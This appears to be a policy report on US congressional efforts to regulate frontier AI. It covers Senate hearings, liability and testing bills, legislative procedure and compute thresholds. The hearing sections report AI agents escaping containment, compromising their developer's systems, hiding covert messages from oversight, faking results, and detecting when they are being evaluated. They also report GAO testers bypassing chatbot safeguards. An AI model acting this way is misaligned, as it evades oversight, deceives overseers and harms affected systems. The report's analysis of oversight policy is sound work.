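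About a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Senator Maria Cantwell cited it at a Commerce Committee hearing on telecommunications to argue for a strong federal testing system. She made the argument in an exchange with Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, whose testimony had also mentioned the breach, according to the committee. Cantwell had already sponsored a bill in 2024 to put the government's AI testing institute into law. The committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it.

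Lori Trahan, a House sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wrote on X that Congress "must hold hearings and move the FRONTIER Act" when it returned from recess, CFO Dive reported. Her bill already contained reporting duties and independent verification, so hearings would serve mainly to build support for it, as Ban and colleagues found hearings on existing bills generally do.

The breach changed the sponsors' argument for the Energy Department testing bill. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also reported that Speaker Mike Johnson, who controlled the House calendar, had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

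### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley now chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that mainly handles disaster management. On 9 September he sent Altman 16 questions about the breach and asked for answers and documents by 1 October. Reuters reported that he accused OpenAI of redacting important details and of recklessly continuing to test after it had detected rogue behavior. In a letter the same day, Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. He also asked how the company had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that the agents had posted on public websites (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

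The hearing took place on 30 September, a day before Hawley's deadline. Altman declined to appear. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

Painter asked the government and AI companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. He warned that agents now work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them closely, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according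 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It had already made a more detailed proposal than Painter's: companies would keep systematic records of such incidents, and independent researchers with access to the models and training data would lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

Several senators supported Painter's call for more public reporting, and the Republican Ashley Moody asked about legislative options for it. But the FRONTIER Act already included incident reporting before the hearing, so that provision did not come from Painter's testimony. His account could help more with details such as which incidents to cover. For example, a duty to report only harm to outsiders would not have applied to the swarm that compromised OpenAI's own systems.

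Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, asked for "embedded evaluations", in which qualified outsiders have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn also wanted developers to keep a model's written reasoning readable by humans. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," explaining that researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English the year before. He said he knew of no reliable technical solution.

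Kokotajlo proposed more disclosure and a limit on the computing power companies use for AI research and development. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power this way, and suggested that cutting the share to, for example, 10% would slow the race to automate that research. None of the bills discussed at the hearing would set such a limit. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos asked for other help, including updated law on sharing cybersecurity information and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack.

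Blumenthal criticized the previous day's "morally binding" White House accord, saying companies could simply stop being "morally bound", and urged support for the Energy Department testing bill instead. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Two Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, worried more about falling behind China, and Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. He had a point about Beijing's interest in control, but a government can restrain dangerous agents at home and still develop more capable AI, so his argument only partly answers Ernst's.

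The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, Krishnan reported.

### Hawley's liability bill

Hawley used the hearing to promote his proposal to make AI companies pay for the damage their agents cause. He had outlined it in a Washington Post op-ed the day before, so it cannot have originated at the hearing. By 1 October, he and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy were announcing plans for the AI Agent Accountability Act.

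The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Much of that law requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorization. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, pointed out at the hearing that if an AI agent breaks into a company's systems on its own initiative, prosecutors may struggle to find a person who intended it. The law lets some victims sue, but not over negligent software design, which is roughly what a victim of a rogue agent would want to allege.

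The Hawley–Murphy bill would cover an operator (the person or company running an agent) that knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop developers and operators. The final text will need to specify whose recklessness counts, because courts normally treat recklessness as a person's state of mind, and an agent may not legally have one.

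The proposal seems to have widened within days. In the op-ed, as MeriTalk summarized it, Hawley wanted prosecutors to be able to charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes. The announced bill also covers developers that had reason to know. The hearing took place between the op-ed and the announcement, so testimony may have prompted the change. But Murphy joined as a co-sponsor in the same period and could equally have asked for it.

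Ohm had recommended more than the bill contains. He wanted developers and deployers to be strictly liable for deaths and serious physical injuries linked to an AI-related cyber incident, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. He also suggested amending the hacking law so that consumers could sue when an agent attacks. Krishnan described Hawley as pushing for strict liability, and some of Hawley's remarks did sound that way ("if you break it, you pay for it"), but the bill Hawley announced would give a defense to developers with reasonable safeguards.

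On 7 October, Trahan separately proposed the CLAIM Act in the House, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). It came a week after the hearing, too soon to suggest that the hearing inspired it. Neither proposal has become law, and Hawley and Murphy will almost certainly have to start again in January.

### Liability compared with a testing duty

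Liability applies after harm occurs. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital has to find out which system was responsible, prove its losses and show that the developer or operator failed to meet the legal standard. If it wins, the company pays, which gives other companies a reason to be more careful. A testing duty requires the developer to check for hacking ability before release, whether or not anyone has been harmed, but it doesn't compensate the hospital.

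The economist Steven Shavell compared liability and regulation in 1984. Liability tends to work better when companies know more about their own risks than a regulator does, because it lets them choose the precautions. It also costs the government less, since courts get involved only when something goes wrong. Regulation tends to work better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

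Frontier AI has features of both situations. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and a test written into law could soon be out of date. Kokotajlo told the Senate that models can increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, so their behavior in tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how they will act in new situations. If he is right, a testing duty could produce reassuring results about a dangerous model. A liability rule would not depend on test results, because it would hold the company responsible for what the model did.

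For the worst harms, though, liability is a poor substitute for testing. A company that helped cause a pandemic could owe more than it was worth, and damages beyond that point would give it little more reason to be careful. The victims would get only part of what they were due, and some would be dead. A test that caught the model's dangerous ability beforehand would help them much more than a later judgment. Murphy's answer is prison for executives, which bankruptcy cannot cancel, but prosecutors would still have to prove the case after the harm was done.

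Some failures also leave no one outside the company with grounds to sue. When AI agents compromise their own developer's infrastructure, the public may never hear of it, even though the failure could be an early sign of serious danger. A reporting duty handles such cases better than liability does. LawAI argues that AI companies know much more about their technology's risks than governments do and may be reluctant to disclose serious incidents unless the law requires it. Liability can add to that reluctance, because an honest report could become evidence in a lawsuit. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford calls pre-deployment testing important but not enough, and wants lawmakers to pair it with reports of harmful events.

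Congress could enact both a testing duty and a liability law. Hawley's liability bill would hold a developer liable only if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack. Without a testing duty, a company might be tempted to avoid testing for this and then dispute what it should have known. A required test report would settle much of that dispute. Hawley also co-sponsors the Energy Department testing bill with Blumenthal, so he has in effect proposed both.

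### The hearings around the change of control

In the last notable hearing before Congress changed hands, on 3 December 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about the risk of advanced chips reaching China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued afterwards that his conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws instead of trusting technology executives, the Associated Press reported. This supports her general case for regulation but gives little guidance on which tests a developer should have to run.

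The next hearings may address AI safety more directly. Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has promised that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. At her request, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. Its investigators got past the safeguards on each in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They judged the resulting plans largely viable, though they had also used outside sources and their own experience. The office agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms.

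In the House, Lieu has privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, Solender reported. The committee could give AI hearings a permanent venue, so they would no longer depend on the interest of a disaster management subcommittee's chair.

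## How a bill moves from referral to enactment

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan package of AI legislation, got partway through the House in 2026, but it had to be broken up to get that far.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). The first of its four titles would have required frontier developers to publish information about their models, undergo outside audits and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. It would also have written CAISI into law. The other three titles covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, including subjects far from model testing, such as college scholarships and liquid cooling.

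Some of the Great American AI Act's text came from older bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* traces part of it to the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill that had been around for years. Reusing older bills gives their sponsors a reason to support the package, but it also adds subjects, which brings in more committees.

The draft's most disputed provision was preemption, which lets federal law override state law. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption would make it do more harm than good.

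Publishing a draft let the sponsors hear such objections before they introduced the bill. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the draft so that they could develop a better bill, and that the process had worked, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The changes included how the bill determined which companies it covered. The draft used annual revenue, while Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the introduced bill based coverage on a company's spending on AI research and development.

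A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split the draft by subject. They introduced the frontier safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). That summer, the House Science Committee approved the bills referred to it.

It is unclear how many AI bills the Science Committee cleared in July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that it cleared 11 and described the FRONTIER Act as separate from them. But Saxena also wrote that the whole draft was split into 11 bills, each sent to the committee responsible for its subject. If some of the 11 went to other committees, the Science Committee cleared fewer than 11. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

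At the time, he hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November. Leaders could then recombine the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December. This is a sensible way to handle a large package because each committee considers only its own part. But it works only if every important part gets through, and the FRONTIER Act contained the testing and reporting duties.

There is no sign that the November hearing took place. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to a Politico report that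 Lau and colleagues summarize. A December vote is still possible in theory, but the bill's two authors no longer agree on what the House would vote on.

### Why jurisdiction shapes the text

After a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to committee on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who compares the text with each committee's jurisdiction. The Speaker names a primary committee and may add others. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that H.R. 9925 went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and also to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee "for a period to be subsequently determined by the Speaker". Each committee may consider only the provisions within its jurisdiction.

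Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection and interstate commerce, so it has the stronger claim to rules for companies. Science oversees NIST, which houses CAISI. The open-ended referral lets the Speaker set Science a deadline if it holds the bill up. Science could also waive its review of the bill, which committees often do in an exchange of letters that preserves their jurisdiction over the subject.

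A sponsor can often predict the referral from the remedies in the bill. If the Commerce Department would impose a civil fine on a developer that skips a required test, the bill can probably stay with Energy and Commerce. If the bill also set a prison sentence for the executive responsible, the Judiciary Committee could claim a role, as Ways and Means could if it taxed untested models. A rule for models the Pentagon buys would involve Armed Services. Each addition might strengthen the testing duty, but it also gives another chair a chance to delay the bill or ask for something in return.

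The draft's table of contents covers subjects that several committees could claim. Changes to the law on advance notice of layoffs concern Education and Workforce, renewing the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 concerns Homeland Security, and a section on financial crimes probably concerns both Judiciary and Financial Services. None of these provisions has much to do with testing a frontier model, but in a single bill the testing duty would have been held up until all of them were settled.

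Jurisdiction also limits what members can add later. House rules require an amendment to be germane, meaning it must concern the same subject as the text it amends. A member of the Science Committee could not attach a general incident-reporting duty to a bill on AI scholarships.

The Senate normally sends a bill to one committee, based on the bill's main subject, so companion bills can take different paths. The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence went to the Commerce Committee in the Senate but to the Oversight Committee in the House. The House probably chose Oversight because the bill would create a new federal department, and that committee handles government reorganization.

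The chair of the committee that receives a bill decides whether it gets a markup. Brett Guthrie will lose that position at Energy and Commerce in January, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace him (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). If Trahan reintroduces the FRONTIER Act with similar provisions, it will probably go to the same committee under a chair from her own party.

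### The dispute over an AI committee

Some senators want to avoid this scattering by creating a committee for AI. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, 2026). On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate Democrats. He proposed a panel with its own "power and resources" to complement the existing committees (Hickenlooper, 2026).

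Van Hollen favored a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost to Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a position. The people who would lose influence are less keen. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chair, wanted to "see the specifics", and Sanders, the expected chair of the health and labor committee, did not endorse the plan, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ted Cruz, the current Republican chair of Commerce, said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, Hakeem Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

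The new committee's role would depend largely on whether it could report legislation, meaning send bills to the floor. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence has this power, but the House's select committee on competition with China does not, so it investigates and makes recommendations while other committees write the bills. An AI committee without this power could hold hearings and employ technical staff, but the FRONTIER Act would still go to Energy and Commerce.

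Most joint committees cannot report bills, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could. From 1946 to 1977 it wrote legislation for both chambers on a technology that the government regarded as dangerous and secret. An AI committee with similar power would solve the referral problem, but the chairs of existing committees would have to vote to give up some of their own authority. They could also fairly object that AI now affects medicine, banking and schools, so a committee responsible for all of it would handle much of Congress's work. A committee limited to frontier models and catastrophic risk would be less open to that objection.

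The Associated Press reported that as of 4 December lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee. If they spend the first months of 2027 on the question, a testing bill may have to wait for their decision.

### The Senate Commerce bills of 2024

A bill may not reach the floor even if only one committee is in charge of it. On 31 July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a group of AI bills at a single markup, but those on testing and reporting went no further.

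The best known was Maria Cantwell's Future of AI Innovation Act, under which the government's AI testing institute, CAISI's predecessor, would have developed voluntary standards and tests. Hickenlooper's VET AI Act would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems. A third bill, by the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have imposed mandatory duties. Companies using AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, would have had to report to the Commerce Department on how they managed the risks. Companies with the most sensitive systems would have had to assess the risks before deployment. The bill regulated uses of AI more than frontier models, but Congress could have applied the same method to frontier developers.

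All three bills had sponsors from both parties. In October 2024, AI companies and advocacy groups jointly urged Congress to authorize the institute by the end of the year, but Congress did not. A committee's approval only makes a bill eligible for the floor. The majority leader, then Schumer, decides which eligible bills the Senate considers. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame his closed forums for the failure of several other AI bills in those years, arguing that the public never learned why the bills mattered. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the failure of the Commerce bills, because the committee debated and approved them in public.

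Thune gained control of the Senate's schedule when he became majority leader in January 2025, but the reporting duty he had proposed still did not become law.

One bill from the same markup, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, became law. It requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but it lapsed because the House did not act in time. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and Trump signed it that May. The bill had sympathetic victims, a narrow and easily understood duty, and the First Lady's support. A duty to test models for biological weapons capability may be as narrow, but it lacks the other advantages.

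### A stand-alone vote

A stand-alone bill can impose any duty or penalty within Congress's constitutional powers, including pre-deployment evaluation, audits and incident reports. In the House it usually needs a "rule" from the Rules Committee that sets the debate time and the amendments members may offer. The House votes on the rule and then on the bill, each by simple majority. The Speaker effectively controls that committee and the calendar, so Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats had little power to force a vote when they asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

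Any senator can prolong debate, so most bills need 60 votes for cloture, the motion that ends debate. This requirement can stop even a mild and popular bill. In September the House voted 417 to 3 to pass H.R. 9340, which would have directed state regulators to consider making large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). That count is consistent with a cloture motion that fell three votes short.

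A large bill can move quickly when leaders want it to. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance its permitting package, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It passed the bill ten days later. Because the Senate had attached its text to a House bill, the House only had to agree to the Senate's amendment. On 30 November the Rules Committee rejected every amendment Democrats offered and sent the package to the floor by 8 votes to 5 (Neenan, *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*, 2026). The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy* (2026) announced final passage the next day, 22 days after the first Senate vote.

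Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, complained that the House had to "take it or leave it" on a complex bill without the usual hearings and markups. Democrats could use the same method for an AI bill in 2027 and would face the same complaint. The objection would be stronger than usual for an AI bill, because a badly worded threshold or incident definition is easy to miss without a markup.

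### Suspension of the rules and unanimous consent

The House considers most uncontroversial bills by suspending its rules. Debate lasts 40 minutes, members cannot offer amendments from the floor, and passage requires two-thirds of those voting. The Speaker decides which bills are considered this way. In the Senate, leaders can ask for unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a recorded vote or days of debate. A single objection blocks the request, and a senator can tell leaders in advance that they plan to object by placing a "hold".

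These routes suit reporting duties that fall on the government. *Broadband Industry Wants House to Pass Permitting Bill This Year* (Neenan, 2026) reports that, on the day it passed the permitting package, the Senate also unanimously passed a bill requiring the Commerce Department to set up a public dashboard for a federal broadband program and publish state progress reports. A bill requiring CAISI to publish summaries of its evaluations would be similar. It would impose no direct duties on developers, though they might still object if the summaries named their models.

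Bills that impose duties on companies can pass this way too. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House under suspension of the rules, by 409 to 2. But a bill that passes one chamber may still see no action in the other. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026. Two months later, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* listed no further progress.

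A requirement that developers report stolen model weights to CAISI within days might be just narrow enough to pass the Senate by unanimous consent, but mandatory testing before release is almost certainly too broad. Senators who put competition with China first, as Joni Ernst did at the September hearing on rogue agents, would have good reason to object, and a single objection would block unanimous consent.

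### The defense authorization act

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach other measures to it. Few members want to defeat the bill, and they have little room to change the final text once it reaches the floor.

Congress has enacted AI law through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) before. The NDAA for fiscal 2021 included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the Great American AI Act would have amended to establish CAISI. Trump vetoed that NDAA for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The override is the best precedent for enacting AI legislation without his signature, but it is weak evidence of how members would vote on AI alone, because they were voting for military pay and programs.

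Duties that concern the military's own use of AI are the easiest to attach. Congress could forbid the Pentagon to use a frontier model until CAISI had tested it, or require the Pentagon's suppliers to report critical safety incidents. The largest developers want government contracts, so such a rule could affect models they also sell to the public. A general duty on every frontier developer is harder to attach because the leaders of the armed services committees normally want the committees responsible for a subject to agree before including a provision on it. House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce would therefore again have a say over the FRONTIER Act.

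The fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act is late. The House passed its version in July, but Democratic objections over total spending and the conflict with Iran stalled the Senate committee's version, S. 4784. Staff began negotiating a compromise in September anyway. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees planned to hold their first meeting in the second half of November. The article describes floor action as unlikely before December but the bill as still likely to become law, though Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on House Armed Services, was unsure whether Trump would sign it.

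The main AI proposals for this year's bill concern chips. After the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang, lawmakers circulated new language restricting exports to China, and both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding restrictions. Nobody has prominently proposed adding the FRONTIER Act, and there is no agreed text to add because its authors are divided.

### Appropriations

The NDAA authorizes programs and sets policy, and appropriations acts supply the money. For instance, the Senate's defense spending bill includes $202.9 billion for service members' pay and benefits, enough for the 3.6% raise in S. 4784, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If Congress put CAISI into law, appropriators would still decide each year whether to fund its testing.

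The appropriations committees can set testing policy indirectly. They could raise the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require it to report its findings to Congress, or bar agencies from spending money on models that nobody has independently tested. The spending ban would bind agencies, so it would affect developers only if they wanted to sell to the government, and it would normally expire with the fiscal year.

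Both chambers have rules against putting new policy into appropriations bills. In the House, a member can raise a point of order, an objection that the text breaks the rules, unless the Rules Committee has waived the rule beforehand. Waivers are common, and large year-end spending bills often include unrelated measures. But leaders can drop a measure from such a bill for reasons unrelated to its merits. In December 2024 they included the TAKE IT DOWN Act in a stopgap spending bill, then dropped it along with much else when Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package.

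The government's stopgap funding runs out on 11 December. Patty Murray, who will chair the Senate Appropriations Committee, and some other Democrats would prefer another short extension into the new year, when their party will control both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine expects the NDAA and defense spending to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If both slip into January, Democrats will have more say over what they contain. But spending bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and members who want to keep the government open may be reluctant to add a fight over AI.

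### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Budget reconciliation avoids the 60-vote requirement. It lets the Senate pass certain changes to spending, taxes and the debt limit by simple majority, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains. Congress must first adopt a budget resolution that tells particular committees how much to change spending or revenue. Only the reconciliation bill that follows goes to the president.

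The Byrd rule keeps most policy not related to the budget out of reconciliation bills. A senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy effect. The Senate parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is, keeping the provision takes 60 votes, which removes the advantage of using reconciliation.

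If Democrats wrote a provision barring developers from releasing a frontier model until CAISI had tested it, the provision would fail because it would hardly change the budget. Adding a $1 million fine for violations would raise a little revenue, but the fine would plainly be incidental to the testing duty. Giving CAISI $500 million to test models would probably survive because it is spending. A tax on training compute might survive too. But if developers could avoid the tax by passing a safety test, opponents would argue that the test was the real purpose, and the parliamentarian might well agree.

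Reconciliation is therefore a good way to fund testing but a poor way to require it. The administration's fiscal 2027 request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through reconciliation, which the Byrd rule would do little to block. In 2025 Republicans tried to include a moratorium on state AI laws in a reconciliation bill by tying it to federal money, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

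### Vote arithmetic for January 2027

In the table, Senate Democrats include the independents who caucus with them. The figures are for a vote in which every member takes part and every Democrat votes yes. The House figure is not final because three of the 435 seats are missing from the 1 December count.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House: ordinary passage | 218 | 259 | 0 |
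| House: suspension of the rules | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| House: veto override | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Senate: reconciliation bill | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Senate: cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate: veto override | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats won all three remaining seats, they would need the votes of 28 House Republicans to override a veto. Absences would also reduce the number of votes needed, because an override requires two-thirds of those voting, while cloture requires 60 votes regardless of how many senators are present.

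Winning four Republican senators looks achievable for a moderate bill. Josh Hawley already sponsors a bill that would mandate testing by the Energy Department, and Cruz has said he hopes the parties will find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate, a quarter of those who will serve there, and 31 in the House, about 18%. Three House Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act when it was introduced. Even if all three return in January and back Trahan's new version, she would need another 28 for an override. One of the three, Obernolte, hasn't backed it so far.

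Preemption could also divide Democrats, as the permitting package did. Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts supported that package while Jeffries was urging Democrats to oppose it. A bill that leaves strong state laws in place should keep more Democratic votes but will attract fewer Republicans and less industry support.

A simple majority of senators could also weaken the filibuster by changing how the Senate applies its rules. Democrats would then no longer need four Republicans for cloture, but Trump could still veto a bill containing a testing duty he opposed. Democrats would still need 11 Republican senators to override that veto.

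Trump's signature therefore matters more than the cloture vote. He has resisted federal AI regulation, though the accord he signed in September leaves open the possibility that its steps will one day become law. Democrats could offer him a bill close to the accord, with internal controls and an outside auditor, or they could add a stronger duty to an NDAA, so that he would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop it. The first approach might produce a weak law, while the second would require the armed services leaders to risk their own bill for AI safety when they are already struggling to agree on Iran this year.

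### The end of the session

Pending bills lapse when this Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. A bill that passes both chambers in the last days of December can still go to Trump, who could sign it in early January. If Congress has adjourned, he could instead let the bill die unsigned, which is a pocket veto that Congress cannot override.

A bill's progress does not carry over to the next Congress. H.R. 9340's 417 House votes will not count then, nor will the Science Committee's approval of its part of the Great American AI Act. A reintroduced bill gets a new number and a new referral, and goes through committee again. Committees can move faster on a bill they have already studied, but they first have to settle their membership, which usually takes several weeks.

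Trahan loses less from the lapse than the sponsors of the Science Committee's bills do. Her bill never got a markup, she is already rewriting it, and she can introduce the new version in a House that her party controls.

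## Which models and companies a law would cover

When Lori Trahan reintroduces the FRONTIER Act, its definitions will determine which developers must test their models and report on them. Bills usually identify these developers by training compute, company size, or model capability, and some combine these criteria. Trump's June 2026 executive order uses only a model's capability in cyber operations. The bills in Congress rely mainly on compute.

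### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, but people often mistake it for a speed. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of American and European rules, describes the threshold in operations per second, which measures how fast a chip runs.

For an ordinary language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

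C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) processed in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Using a parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct it takes about four more operations.

For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above a 10^26 threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just below a 10^25 threshold, but training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it above.

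Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only some of the parameters for each token. Estimates of their training compute should count only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above a 10^25 threshold.

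Developers know these numbers, but the leading American companies generally don't publish them for their newest models, so outsiders have to estimate compute from hardware. If a company ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the total would be about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If only a third of the chips were working on that model, the total would be about 10^26, which is the threshold. Public estimates for 2026 models can therefore suggest who is covered, but a regulator would need the developer's records to prove it.

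### Thresholds in the federal proposals

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which CSIS says inspired the American bills. The table gives the thresholds in the main federal proposals. Its FRONTIER Act figures come from the bill text on Trahan's website, dated 22 July 2026, and her revision may change them. The figures for Hawley and Blumenthal's Energy Department testing bill come from Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site. Those for the Great American AI Act draft come from Roll Call, and those for the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill come from The Standard. Anthropic (2026) set out its own thresholds in a June policy framework.

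| Proposal | Training compute (operations) | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | More than 10^26 | Not in the definition |
| Great American AI Act draft, large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No minimum |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
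| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Sanders–Casar House bill | At least 10^25 | Not in the definition |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending per year |

Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would have to report on its models and on critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit, and very large ones would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on an online forum, puts roughly five companies in the very large group.

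FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also credits the bill with fixing a gap in the June draft, which had a revenue requirement even for its basic category, "frontier developer". A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without having any duties under the draft. The introduced bill covers such a laboratory, but only in the lowest tier, because a company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to count as a large developer. A company that spent $3 billion on AI and had no customers would have to file reports but would not need an audit. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem by requiring companies to meet either a revenue test or a spending test, rather than both.

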